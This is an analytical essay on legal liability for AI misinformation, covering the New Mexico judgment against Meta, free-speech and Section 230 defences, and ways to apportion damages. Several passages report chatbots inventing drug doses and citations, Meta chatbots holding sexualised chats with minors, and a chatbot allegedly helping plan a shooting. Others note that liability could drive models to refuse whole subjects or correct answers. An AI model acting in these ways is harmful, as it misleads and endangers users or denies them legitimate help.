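Meta said it would appeal. Searchlight New Mexico reported that by 26 August, about ten days before the usual deadline, Meta had not done so but had asked to post a $1.8 billion bond to stop the state from collecting the money during an appeal. Under the judgment, such a bond also pauses the five-year period for Meta's other obligations. Biedscheid still had to decide who would administer the fund and how the state would draw money from it.

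The safeguards may also take time. PBS reports that Meta has no deadline to introduce them and that nobody knows how well they will work.

On 26 August, Meta announced a $17 billion settlement of a similar multistate lawsuit that New Mexico had declined to join. A spokesperson for New Mexico's justice department told Searchlight New Mexico that the state had won more than eight times as much per person as it would have received in the multistate case. If that comparison includes the jury's penalty, the abatement fund alone is worth about five times as much per person. But the settlement was a surer route for the other states, because New Mexico could still lose the money on appeal, as Oklahoma did in its opioid case.

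The two New Mexico awards total $942 million. Fortune (2026) compares that with Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion. The awards equal roughly six days of that profit, which is a weak deterrent from one small state, though similar awards elsewhere would add up.

### Could an AI misinformation case follow the same steps?

The factory analogy fits a chatbot less well than it fits Instagram, because a chatbot's false answers are part of its product. An order to give fewer false answers would change the product directly, and Biedscheid avoided such orders for Meta's algorithms. An abatement fund would raise fewer difficulties, because it can pay for corrections without the court telling the developer how to write answers.

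A state suing over AI misinformation could define the harm better than New Mexico did by asking for a limit on the error rate, which a monitor could measure. The closest requirement in Biedscheid's order is that Meta improve its detection of new child abuse images by at least 5 percent over five years.

Some burdens on public institutions have clear equivalents in AI misinformation, such as the time courts spend on invented citations or the work election offices do to correct wrong polling dates. These costs are easy to document but may be small. Suppose a state's courts receive 2,000 filings a year with invented citations, and each takes three hours of staff time at $100 an hour. The cost would be $600,000 a year, or $3 million over five years.

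*Compere* may be more useful to a state suing over medical misinformation. An unskilled practitioner gives bad advice to one patient at a time, much as a chatbot does, and New Mexico's Supreme Court still saw a danger to the whole community. At least in New Mexico, that weakens the argument that a million misinformed patients have suffered only private injuries. A developer would answer that the 1940 case concerned illegal medical practice, whereas a chatbot gives general information.

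New Mexico's evidence on causation would be much harder to match. The state had a survey that asked the same students about their social media use and their mental health, and Meta's own count showed that an average of about 180,000 teenagers aged 13 to 17 used Instagram there each month. A health survey could ask patients whether they had consulted a chatbot and whether they had stopped taking a medicine. But students know how often they use social media, while patients who read a wrong answer usually do not know it was wrong. The survey would therefore measure only chatbot use, and a state would need the developer's logs to measure exposure to falsehoods.

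The attributable fraction might also be too small. In the earlier medicine example it was about 3 percent, and a developer could argue that this is not the "significant link" that New Mexico's jury instructions require. Small fractions are more vulnerable to confounding. If hidden differences between the groups accounted for three percentage points of each estimate, correcting for them would reduce Ward's 21 percent to a still substantial 18 percent, but would reduce the 3 percent to zero.

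Proving that a developer acted unreasonably should be easier. Biedscheid relied on internal documents, including a 2018 report that described some of Meta's features as "addictive-like", and on the jury's finding that Meta had broken consumer protection law. A state suing an AI developer could likewise ask a jury to decide first whether the company had exaggerated its chatbot's reliability. Biedscheid was also unsympathetic to Meta's surprise that people used its AI chatbots in ways it had not intended, and ordered it to prevent romantic or sexualised conversations between the chatbots and minors. A developer who argues that users should have checked the answers may get a similar response.

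The repairs would be hard to price because no established service corrects false beliefs. Clinics already provide screening and treatment, so an economist can look up those costs. Under Biedscheid's limit to current and highly probable harm, a state could probably recover the cost of correcting answers that patients still believe. It could not recover the cost of news reporting that nobody did in past years.

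To calculate market shares, a court would need to know which companies supplied the false information. Teenagers know whether they are using Instagram or TikTok, but readers of a web article seldom know which model wrote it. Calculating shares would therefore be practical only for answers people get directly from a chatbot.

The harm in New Mexico was also less diffuse than the harm from most AI misinformation. Many of the teenagers had suffered serious injuries, and thousands of families have sued Meta themselves. Biedscheid's reasoning doesn't require injuries that severe, but much of the evidence came from them. A psychiatrist, for example, described children sleeping in hospital hallways. A state suing over 50 million lost minutes would have no comparable witness.

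Fortune (2026) reports that New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, is preparing to sue an AI company over a chatbot. Torrez says children have formed emotional attachments to it, so the case may again be about children's wellbeing rather than the accuracy of the chatbot's answers.

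## What free-speech law and platform immunity allow

In the United States, the First Amendment and Section 230 are both barriers to holding a developer responsible for AI misinformation, whether through a lawsuit or a new statute. The First Amendment limits the government's power to punish speech, and Section 230 stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of other people's content. Congress could repeal Section 230 but cannot override the First Amendment by statute.

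### Why the law protects some false statements

In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to strike down a law that made it a crime to lie about receiving military medals. Xavier Alvarez, a California water board member, had falsely told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. The government argued that false statements deserve no protection because they have no value. The leading opinion rejected that argument but accepted that governments can punish fraud, perjury and defamation, because those laws require some harm besides the falsehood itself.

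Justice Stephen Breyer, who agreed with the result, added that laws against lying often require proof of specific harm to identifiable victims. That requirement makes it hard to get a remedy for diffuse harm. In the earlier medicine example, an assessor could show that AI answers led 3,000 people to stop taking a drug but could not identify any of them.

The First Amendment applies to private lawsuits over speech. *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* (Tone, 2026) traces this rule to *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which an Alabama jury had awarded a public official $500,000 over a newspaper advertisement that contained factual errors. The Supreme Court rejected Alabama's argument that the First Amendment did not apply between private parties, because a court exercises state power when it enforces tort law against speech. It also held that free debate needs room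 for honest mistakes, so a public official who sues must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

Publishers can avoid liability even for errors that cause serious injury. In 1988 two people ate wild mushrooms that a published guide described as safe, and both needed liver transplants. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a federal appeals court ruled that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. Tone, who works for the free-speech group FIRE, thinks courts should treat a chatbot's general information the same way.

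The comparison is imperfect because Putnam neither wrote nor edited the guide, whereas a developer's model composes the answer. The court also treated earlier cases about faulty aeronautical charts as different because it saw the charts as technical tools, like a compass. A plaintiff could argue that a chatbot's answer about a drug dose is closer to a chart than to a book of ideas.

### Why harm to public debate is the hardest to regulate

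The table shows what a court would have to decide about four kinds of AI output.

| AI output | Who is harmed | What the court must decide |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong dose for a medicine | Patients who take it | What the approved label says |
| A wrong polling date | Voters in one area | What the official date is |
| An exaggerated account of a vaccine's risks | People who refuse the vaccine and those they infect | How to weigh the medical evidence |
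| A slanted account of a war | Everyone who takes part in public debate | Which interpretation of events is fair |

The further down the table a harm appears, the more general it is and the closer a court comes to ruling on opinions. This is because a falsehood damages public debate by changing what people think about public questions on which citizens disagree. For example, a government with the power to punish misleading accounts of a war could use that power against its critics.

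Free-speech law can allow a ban on misinformation that affects many people. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court said it did not doubt that states may ban messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. A wrong polling date can affect a whole electorate, but the date is a matter of fact, not opinion. Such a ban would still not cover a chatbot's mistake, because nobody intended to mislead voters.

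Limiting a law to clear falsehoods would make it easier to defend but would not address most of the harm. In the study of vaccine content on Facebook, links that fact-checkers flagged as false accounted for only about 2 percent of the estimated fall in people's intention to get vaccinated. To address the rest, a government would have had to penalise stories such as the Chicago Tribune's, which had an accurate headline.

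### Whose words does a chatbot produce?

Section 230 protects a company only if the case meets all three parts of a test, which the New Mexico First Judicial District Court set out in its judgment against Meta:

1. The company provides or uses an interactive computer service.
2. The claim treats the company as the publisher or speaker of information.
3. Another "information content provider" supplied that information.

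Section 230 protects a chatbot's developer from a claim if the chatbot is an interactive computer service, the claim treats the developer as the publisher or speaker of the information, and someone else provided that information. An online chatbot almost certainly meets the first condition, and a claim over a false answer usually meets the second. The third is disputed. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information, so a developer can lose its protection even if other people contributed to an answer.

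Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a member of Congress, thinks it does not protect chatbot output, according to Brown's *Does Section 230 Protect AI*. Some lawyers think a chatbot's answers should be immune because the model learned from other people's writing and responds to a user's prompt. An article in the Daily Journal counters with law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also speak by rearranging words they have encountered, and can still be liable for defamation.

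Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) argue in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that liability for an AI system's output depends on how the system produces its text.

| Method | What the system does | Is it likely to be immune? |
|---|---|---|
| Plain generation | Composes an answer from patterns learned in training | Usually not |
| Summary of search results | Finds web pages and paraphrases them | Uncertain |
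| Verbatim quotation | Copies passages from existing pages | Yes, unless the selection changes the meaning |

An AI system can mislead people even when it only quotes someone else. Henderson and colleagues describe a system that was asked what to do during a seizure and answered with a medical website's list of what not to do. They think a court might deny immunity in that case, because the system created the dangerous advice by choosing what to quote.

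Courts have tolerated some distortion, however. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result ran together text from two unrelated cases, making it look as though Colin O'Kroley had been involved in a case of indecency with a child. A federal appeals court still held that Google was immune.

Summaries are harder to classify because they can contain a source's error or a new one. Suppose an auditor finds 1,000 false claims in AI summaries, of which 600 repeat what a linked page says and 400 appear in none of the sources. The developer would have a reasonable argument for immunity over the 600 but a poor one over the 400. An auditor preparing evidence for a lawsuit should therefore record whether each false claim came from a source. Awkwardly, a chatbot might be immune when it accurately repeats foreign propaganda but liable when it garbles a reliable newspaper's report.

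### What courts have decided since ChatGPT

The most relevant ruling came in *Bouck v. Meta*, a suit over scam ads for a Chinese penny stock. The plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI tool had written some of the false text, and in March 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judge's reasoning that the scammers had inspired the language but it was "still the creation of Meta". In *Suddeth v. Meta*, decided the same day, the judge held that Meta was immune from a claim that its algorithms had spread similar ads, because the scammers had written the content themselves.

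*Bouck* supports the view that Section 230 does not cover newly generated text, but it is a limited precedent. When ruling on Section 230, the judge had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. In June the judge dismissed the case because a different federal statute barred the plaintiffs from suing under state law over any false statements by Meta that led people to buy shares.

As of August 2026, no court had settled whether platform immunity covers AI summaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). Congress has not settled the question either. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to make clear that AI companies have no immunity for what their systems generate, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting, Fortune (2025) reports.

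Henderson and colleagues worry that the current rules discourage developers from correcting falsehoods. A company that copies harmful text word for word may be immune, while one that pays people to write better answers looks more like the author of whatever errors remain. Its corrections may also be evidence that it knew about the problem. They suggest relying on another part of Section 230, which protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith, so that a developer would not face greater liability for trying to remove falsehoods. The Daily Journal article objects that this provision is about moderating someone else's content. Congress could resolve the problem by stating that corrections do not count against a developer.

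Defeating a developer's Section 230 defence can strengthen its First Amendment defence. To show that Section 230 does not apply, a plaintiff argues that the AI's answer is the developer's own expression. The developer can then reply that the First Amendment protects that expression.

### The line between design and content

Judge Biedscheid relied on three cases from other courts to treat New Mexico's claim against Meta as a claim about design, which Section 230 does not bar.

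In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued after three young men died in a high-speed car crash, just after one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displays the user's speed. The parents argued that the filter encouraged dangerous driving, and a federal appeals court let the claim proceed because it did not depend on anything other users had posted. In *TikTok v. Eighth Judicial District Court* (2025), Nevada's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to features that allegedly kept children on the app for as long as possible.

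In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), TikTok's algorithm had recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting the challenge. The appeals court denied TikTok immunity under Section 230 because it regarded the recommendation as TikTok's own "expressive activity". *Lemmon* had instead avoided Section 230 by treating the filter as a product. The reasoning in *Anderson* also conflicts with *Suddeth*, in which spreading other people's ads was immune.

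Biedscheid applied the same distinction in the remedies. For features closely tied to content, such as recommendation algorithms, the order relies on warnings and education instead of restrictions.

The Supreme Court could upset this arrangement. In August 2026, Meta (2026) asked it to review a Nevada decision that allowed design claims. Meta argues that both Section 230 and the First Amendment protect decisions about how to publish content. MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026) reports a similar request over a Massachusetts ruling.

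### Would a duty of accuracy count as design?

A plaintiff might describe AI misinformation as a design problem, but courts do not always accept such descriptions. Tone describes a suit against Netflix by the family of a girl who killed herself after the release of a series that depicted a teenager's suicide. The family blamed the algorithm that recommended the series. The court rejected the claim, saying, "Without the content, there would be no claim." A developer would make the same argument against almost any suit over a false answer.

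Some duties regulate content much less directly than others. One is a duty to calibrate, which means making a model's stated confidence match how often it is right. Suppose an assistant describes 1,000 answers as 90 percent certain, but only 700 are correct. The developer could comply by changing the stated certainty to 70 percent, without removing any answers. A regulator would still have to decide which answers were correct, so it should test the assistant on questions with undisputed answers. Calibration may also take technical work. Henderson and colleagues cite research on earlier models in which answers produced with "100 percent" certainty were among the least accurate.

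A duty to cite could require that every document a chatbot cites exists and supports the claim it is cited for. A regulator could check both without deciding whether the document is right. That makes the duty easier to defend but limits its value, because a chatbot could comply while accurately citing propaganda.

The First Amendment also restricts duties to warn, because they compel companies to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". A federal appeals court struck down California's cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagree about whether it causes cancer. A notice that an assistant got 5 percent of factual questions wrong in an independent test would probably be acceptable, but one saying that it "spreads vaccine misinformation" probably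 would not. Specific warnings also make more practical sense, since the Canadian experiment on AI warnings found that general ones can make people doubt true news.

A duty not to say false things about vaccines plainly regulates content, because it singles out a subject and requires officials to decide which claims about it are false. It would also give developers a reason to make their models refuse all questions about vaccines. A rule that covers every subject and governs how a model handles evidence and uncertainty would have a better chance of surviving a free-speech challenge. Even that rule could fail if courts decide that a chatbot's way of presenting information is protected speech.

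### Can speech be a public nuisance?

The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free enterprise and limited government, thinks nuisance claims over speech should usually fail. *Public Nuisance & the First Amendment*, by its general counsel (Andrews, 2026), begins with *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Minnesota had allowed courts to shut down "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspapers as public nuisances, and the Supreme Court held that calling a newspaper a nuisance did not remove its constitutional protection. In 1980 the Court also rejected a Texas nuisance law that let judges ban films before anyone had shown them.

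Andrews argues that paying damages or funding abatement deters speech as much as a fine would. The legal standard is also a problem, because a jury has to decide whether an interference is "unreasonable" by weighing the social costs of the defendant's conduct against its benefits. In *United States v. Stevens* (2010), the Supreme Court refused to make protection for speech depend on that kind of weighing. Andrews adds that speakers who cannot tell what a jury will later find unreasonable will say less.

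A state could respond by narrowing its claim. Andrews concedes that false or misleading commercial speech has no protection, so the state could sue over advertisements that exaggerate a chatbot's reliability. It could also limit the claim to errors that nobody defends, such as invented court cases. Unlike the newspaper in *Near*, which was accusing officials of corruption, no developer would describe a fictitious precedent as its opinion.

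The remedy also matters, because an abatement fund would answer false statements with corrections, much as the leading opinion in *Alvarez* recommended. Andrews's point about deterrence still applies, since a developer facing a large enough bill would restrict its model. But a bill limited to the cost of correcting specific, known errors would give the developer less reason to avoid whole subjects.

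*Stevens* is also less of an obstacle than Andrews suggests, because the government in that case wanted to remove a whole category of speech from First Amendment protection. In defamation cases, juries already decide whether a speaker took reasonable care over a false statement about a private person. But defamation law protects a particular person's reputation, and a nuisance claim would involve no such person. The reply is therefore persuasive for invented precedents and wrong drug doses, but not for a claim that a developer has damaged public debate in general.

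### Is chatbot output speech at all?

No court appears to have issued a final ruling on whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes. The closest is a preliminary decision in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit brought by the mother of a teenager who killed himself after using the company's role-playing chatbot. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), the company compared its chatbots to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects.

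On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case against Character Technologies proceed. Cheddar reports that she was "not prepared" to hold that the company's AI output was speech "at this stage", but allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive that output. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no appeals court will review the decision. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* criticises Conway's analysis as cursory.

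In a lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

The main argument against giving chatbot output free-speech protection is that no person means to say it. When a model invents a drug dose, no one at the company believes the claim or wants to express it. But if chatbot output had no protection, a government could ban any output that criticised it, and users would lose access to that criticism. Courts will therefore probably grant some protection, if only for the users' sake. They would still have to decide how much protection a false statement of fact deserves when no human chose to make it.

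### How European law balances speech against other interests

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects freedom of expression but allows restrictions set out in law and necessary in a democratic society for certain purposes, including protecting health and other people's rights. European judges ask whether a restriction is proportionate, so they openly do the kind of weighing that the US Supreme Court rejected in *Stevens*.

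False statements have some legal protection. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man whom Ukraine had convicted for handing out a few copies of a forged newspaper, which reported that a presidential candidate had died. The court noted that people may share information even if they strongly suspect it is untrue, and it considered the punishment disproportionate.

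European immunity is also narrower. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts users' content can lose its protection if it knows that content is illegal and does not act quickly to remove it. The protection covers information that users provide, so a developer would again have to argue that its chatbot's words are someone else's. But most misinformation is legal in Europe, and losing immunity does not make a company liable for lawful falsehoods.

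European governments therefore have more room to impose a duty of accuracy, provided they can justify it. A statistical estimate of the harm would help show that a restriction was proportionate, even if nobody could identify the victims. The government would also have to explain why a milder measure, such as a correction or a warning, would not be enough.

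## Dividing responsibility among developers, deployers, platforms and users

If a claim over AI misinformation survives the free-speech and immunity defences, a court must still decide which companies should pay and how much each owes.

### Who could have stopped a false claim about a medicine

Suppose a journal retracts a study that recommended a dangerous dose of a drug, but copies stay online. A developer trains a model on them, and a deployer builds the model into a writing tool for health websites. A website owner asks the tool for an article about the drug and posts it without checking. A search engine then shows the article to thousands of people.

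Suppose users of 20 such tools publish 500,000 articles in a year. Of these, 10,000 contain a false claim about a drug, and people view those articles 10 million times. The table uses invented figures to compare what each party could have achieved by acting alone.

| Party | Precaution | Cost | Harmful views prevented | Cost per thousand views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal | Mark the study as retracted wherever copies appear | $40,000 | 200,000 | $200 |
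| Developer | Train the model to check drug advice against approved labels | $600,000 | 7.5 million | $80 |
| Deployers | Connect each of the 20 tools to a drug database | $1 million | 5 million | $200 |
| Users | Spend 15 minutes checking each of the 500,000 articles | $3 million | 9 million | $333 |
| Search engine | Have doctors review the most-read health pages | $400,000 | 4 million | $100 |

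If a thousand harmful views do $150 worth of harm, it is worth taking either the developer's precaution or the search engine's, but not both. Once the developer has acted, only 2.5 million harmful views remain. If the search engine's doctors still caught 40 percent of them, their review would cost $400 per thousand views prevented, more than the $150 of harm those views would do.

Economists use the term "least-cost avoider" for the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) cites several economic analyses that find this tends to be the developer. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that fixing some problems once, in the model, is more reliable than asking every company that builds on it to add its own safeguards. This reasoning applies to any error that a model repeats across many products, although neither work is about misinformation.

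Developers can reply that they know less than deployers about how people will use their models. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points out that the developer of a general-purpose model is much further removed from the eventual harm than the maker of a single-purpose tool. The deployer knows that its customers write about medicines, while the developer may not.

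Making the developer pay for all the harm would also let a deployer switch off a safety check without facing liability. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economics of accident law to argue that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that escapes liability will spend too little on prevention.

Some laws already divide responsibility along the supply chain, but none was written to address wrong answers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that under the EU's AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system takes on the legal duties of its provider. An ordinary writing tool would probably not count as high-risk. A Colorado law covers automated decisions about consumers. Davis Wright Tremaine expects it to take effect in January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower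 Statute*, 2026). According to Finnegan, the law divides fault for discrimination between developer and deployer based on how much each was to blame, and protects the developer if the deployer used the system in an unintended way.

### Errors nobody asked for and lies that somebody ordered

A developer's share of responsibility should be largest when the user did nothing to cause the model's error, as when a patient asks for the safe dose of a drug and a chatbot invents one. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI models that reproduce copyrighted work. It calls strict liability for users "neither just nor effective", because punishment cannot deter copying that users do not control. It proposes that the model's provider should pay if the copied work appeared too often in the training data.

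When a campaign worker asks a chatbot for a fake story about a rival, the worker is the main wrongdoer, and the developer is responsible at most for what its model added. If the campaign would have written 600 of its 1,000 fake stories by hand, AI added the other 400. Even those are hard to blame on one developer, because a worker refused by one chatbot can try another. Every developer could argue that its refusal would have changed nothing. If courts accepted that argument from all of them, no developer would have a legal reason to refuse.

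A user who asks a leading question, such as why a vaccine causes infertility, has supplied the falsehood but may sincerely want to know. Developers can expect such questions and train their models to challenge the premise, so responsibility for an answer that accepts it should fall mostly on them. A user who deliberately tricks a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards deserves a larger share of the responsibility than one who asks sincerely.

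### How three paint companies came to owe $1.15 billion

Courts usually begin with but-for causation, meaning that the harm would not have occurred without the defendant's conduct. The substantial factor test can be easier to meet. In California, for example, the defendant's contribution need only be more than negligible or theoretical. If more than one defendant is responsible, a court can impose several liability, under which each pays only its own share, or joint and several liability, under which the plaintiff can collect the whole sum from any one of them. A defendant that pays more than its share can try to recover the excess from the others.

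The California Court of Appeal's decision in *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products Company* (2017) shows how broadly these rules can apply. Ten California cities and counties had sued over lead paint in homes, and the trial court had ordered three companies to pay $1.15 billion into an abatement fund. The companies argued that nobody had shown whose paint was on the walls. The appeals court held that this was irrelevant because the companies' wrong was promoting lead paint for use inside homes while knowing it was dangerous.

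All three companies had taken part in a trade association's campaign in the 1930s, in which lumber producers handed out two million leaflets recommending white lead or paint containing it. The court found it reasonable to infer that some people had followed this advice. It relied on an earlier ruling that "a very minor force that does cause harm is a substantial factor". Painters, architects and neglectful owners had also contributed, but that did not excuse the companies.

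The court also upheld joint and several liability for the whole harm. The companies had to show how to divide the harm, and in its *Brief in Opposition* (2018) to the US Supreme Court, California said they had offered no factual basis for doing so. But the appeals court found no evidence that promotions before 1951 had led people to use lead paint decades later. It therefore excluded homes built after 1950 and ordered the trial court to recalculate the fund.

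A state could use this reasoning against developers that advertised their chatbots for medical advice while knowing that they made dangerous errors, and it might not have to show which chatbot misled which patient. However, developers usually advertise their own products, while the leaflets promoted lead paint in general. An advertisement for one chatbot would not explain why people believed another, unless the state could show that the companies together persuaded the public to trust chatbots.

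### Where jurors put the machine's share

Joint and several liability protects victims when some defendants cannot pay, but it can be harsh on solvent defendants. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim and a rich defendant are each 1 percent at fault and a poor defendant is 98 percent at fault. The victim could collect $99,000 from the rich defendant.

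Nguyen and colleagues also tested how people divide fault when an AI system seems to deserve some of it. They gave each of 199 Americans two of four stories, including one about a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system, and 36 percent blamed the AI system at least once. The researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

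When participants divided responsibility again without the AI, the victim or the user received a noticeably larger share in 73 percent of the answers that had blamed the AI. Some of this increase came from rescaling the remaining shares to add up to 100 percent, but in 27 percent of the answers the increase was larger than rescaling would produce. One participant first assigned 10 percent to the victim, 40 percent to the deployer, 35 percent to the user and 15 percent to the AI. Without the AI, the participant assigned 25 percent to the victim and 30 percent to the deployer. If the victim had lost $100,000, that change would have cut the compensation from $90,000 to $75,000.

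Nguyen and colleagues suggest protecting victims by making anyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly and severally liable. This would help when blame moves from a rich deployer to a poor user, but not when it moves to the victim, because courts first reduce the damages by the victim's own share of the blame. The stories involved individual victims. In a suit over AI misinformation, the equivalent risk is that jurors will blame readers for believing what a chatbot told them.

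### Paying by market share

Sometimes a plaintiff knows which product caused the harm but not which company made it. The Supreme Court of California dealt with this problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her tumour on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from the same formula, and after so many years nobody could tell whose pills her mother had taken.

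An earlier case, *Summers v. Tice* (1948), offered a partial answer. Two hunters carelessly fired towards a man, and one shot hit him in the eye. The court held both hunters liable unless one could prove that the shot was not his. In *Sindell*, however, only five companies were involved in the appeal, and perhaps none of them had made the pills.

The court decided Sindell could sue if the defendants had together sold a "substantial" share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would pay in proportion to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it began making DES only after Sindell was born. With damages of $1 million, a company that sold 20 percent of the drug would owe $200,000. If all the victims sued, each company would pay for roughly the harm its own pills had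 done.

Justice Frank Richardson objected in dissent that a company might have to pay for an injury it probably did not cause. That objection is weaker when a state sues over harm to a whole population, because every large supplier almost certainly caused some of it. A more serious difficulty is that AI models make errors at different rates, whereas one company's DES was as dangerous as another's.

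### Three ways to divide $10 million

Dividing liability by market share suits cases in which nobody knows which company caused which injury. Van Velthoven and van Wijck distinguish this uncertainty from joint causation, in which several causes combine to produce one harm and it may be clear how they did so.

Suppose false output about a vaccine causes an outbreak only if the total exceeds 80 units, and the outbreak costs $10 million. Firm A's model produces 60 units and firm B's produces 40. The outbreak would not have happened if either firm had produced nothing, so under but-for causation each is responsible for the full $10 million. If liability is instead divided by market share, A owes $6 million and B owes $4 million.

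The Shapley value, a formula from game theory, gives a different answer. It averages the harm each firm adds across every order in which the firms could be added. If A comes first, its 60 units cause no harm, and adding B's 40 units causes the whole $10 million. If B comes first, adding A's units causes the whole $10 million. Each firm's average is therefore $5 million.

The answers change if the outbreak needs less false output.

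| Output above which the outbreak occurs | But-for causation | Market share | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 units | A $10 million, B $10 million | A $6 million, B $4 million | A $5 million, B $5 million |
| 50 units | A $10 million, B nothing | A $6 million, B $4 million | A $10 million, B nothing |
| 30 units | Neither pays | A $6 million, B $4 million | A $5 million, B $5 million |

At 30 units, each firm can truthfully say that the outbreak would have happened without it, just as each developer can say that a liar would have found another chatbot. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* (Lando and Schweizer, 2021) shows why this weakens deterrence. Suppose two firms pollute a lake. Either one alone would kill 70 fish, and together they kill 100. Each fish is worth $1, and each firm could stop polluting for $49. Under but-for causation, each firm pays only $30, for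 the fish that would have lived if it alone had stopped, so both may prefer to pollute. If each firm instead paid its Shapley value, it would owe $50, the average of the $70 in harm it causes alone and the $30 it adds when the other firm also pollutes, so both would stop.

Lando and Schweizer found that negligence rules, under which a careful firm owes nothing, give firms the right incentives if the careless firms' payments together cover the whole harm. Dividing the bill can weaken deterrence when firms have to pay however careful they were. In the 80-unit case, suppose either firm could prevent the outbreak by spending $5.5 million to cut its output by 20 units. A firm that expects a $5 million bill would rather pay that than make the cut. A firm that expects a $10 million bill would make the cut, but charging both firms that much would collect twice the cost of the outbreak. That might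 be acceptable as a fine but not as compensation.

If the main aim is to ensure the public gets its money, joint and several liability works best, since the state can collect $10 million from A even if B is bankrupt. Fairness is harder to judge. B may think equal shares are unfair because it produced a third less than A, while A can answer that both contributions were equally necessary. *Responsibility based allocation of cartel damages* (2023) argues that the Shapley value is the best way for members of a price-fixing cartel to share the compensation they owe.

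Courts may also want to make a more careless company pay more. *How to share joint liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2013) does this by giving each wrongdoer a weight. In the 80-unit case, if A's misconduct was twice as bad as B's, A would owe about $6.7 million and B about $3.3 million. In the 50-unit case, B would still owe nothing, because its output made no difference. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) argues that this matches the approach in the American Law Institute's newer summary of tort law, which divides harm first by causation and then by responsibility.

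A Shapley value can also divide harm along a supply chain. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) describes a rule that in effect assigns an equal share of the harm to every route to the victim, then splits each share equally among the parties along that route. Suppose one route runs directly from the developer to the reader, and another also passes through a deployer and a search engine. The developer would owe half of the total for the direct route and a sixth for the longer one, or two-thirds, while the deployer and the search engine would owe a sixth each. These shares depend only on the routes, so a court would still have to consider who had been careless.

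It makes sense to let the state collect the full cost of an abatement fund from any responsible company and have the companies divide it among themselves afterwards. The public would then not have to wait while the companies argue over how to split the cost.

### Counting users, answers or false answers

The New Mexico judge reduced Meta's bill to reflect its market share but did not say what that share measured. If two companies supplied all the AI assistants in a state, the choice of measure could determine which one owes more.

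| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 million (75 percent) | 2 million (25 percent) |
| Factual answers a day | 30 million (60 percent) | 20 million (40 percent) |
| Error rate | 2 percent | 7 percent |
| False answers a day | 600,000 (30 percent) | 1.4 million (70 percent) |

User numbers are easy to obtain, but splitting a $10 million bill in proportion to them would charge A $7.5 million even though B gives more than twice as many false answers. Splitting it by number of answers would account for how heavily people use each assistant, but neither method would reward a company for becoming more accurate.

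Dividing the bill by the number of false answers would reduce what B owes if B became more accurate. If B halved its error rate, its false answers would fall from 1.4 million to 700,000 a day, and the total would fall from 2 million to 1.3 million. If harm is proportional to false answers, the bill would drop from $10 million to $6.5 million. B would owe $3.5 million instead of $7 million, and A would still owe $3 million. A court that forgot to reduce the bill would charge A about $4.6 million because B had improved.

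This method needs independent grading of real answers, because a company that graded its own would gain by overlooking errors. It also rewards refusing to answer, even when the model would have answered correctly. Counting only false answers about the subject of the lawsuit, such as medicines, would at least keep unrelated errors from affecting the shares. The court in *Sindell* similarly counted only DES sold to prevent miscarriages.

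### Tracing text to a model

Server logs are the best evidence of which model gave an answer, because they record the question, the reply and the model version. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) describes a copyright case in which a court ordered OpenAI to produce a sample of 20 million chat logs and let the company remove identifying details with its own tool. This arrangement protects users' privacy but leaves the defendant in charge of preparing the evidence against it. Logs are less useful for tracing a web article to a model, because an editor may have rewritten the text and the investigator may not know which company's logs to search.

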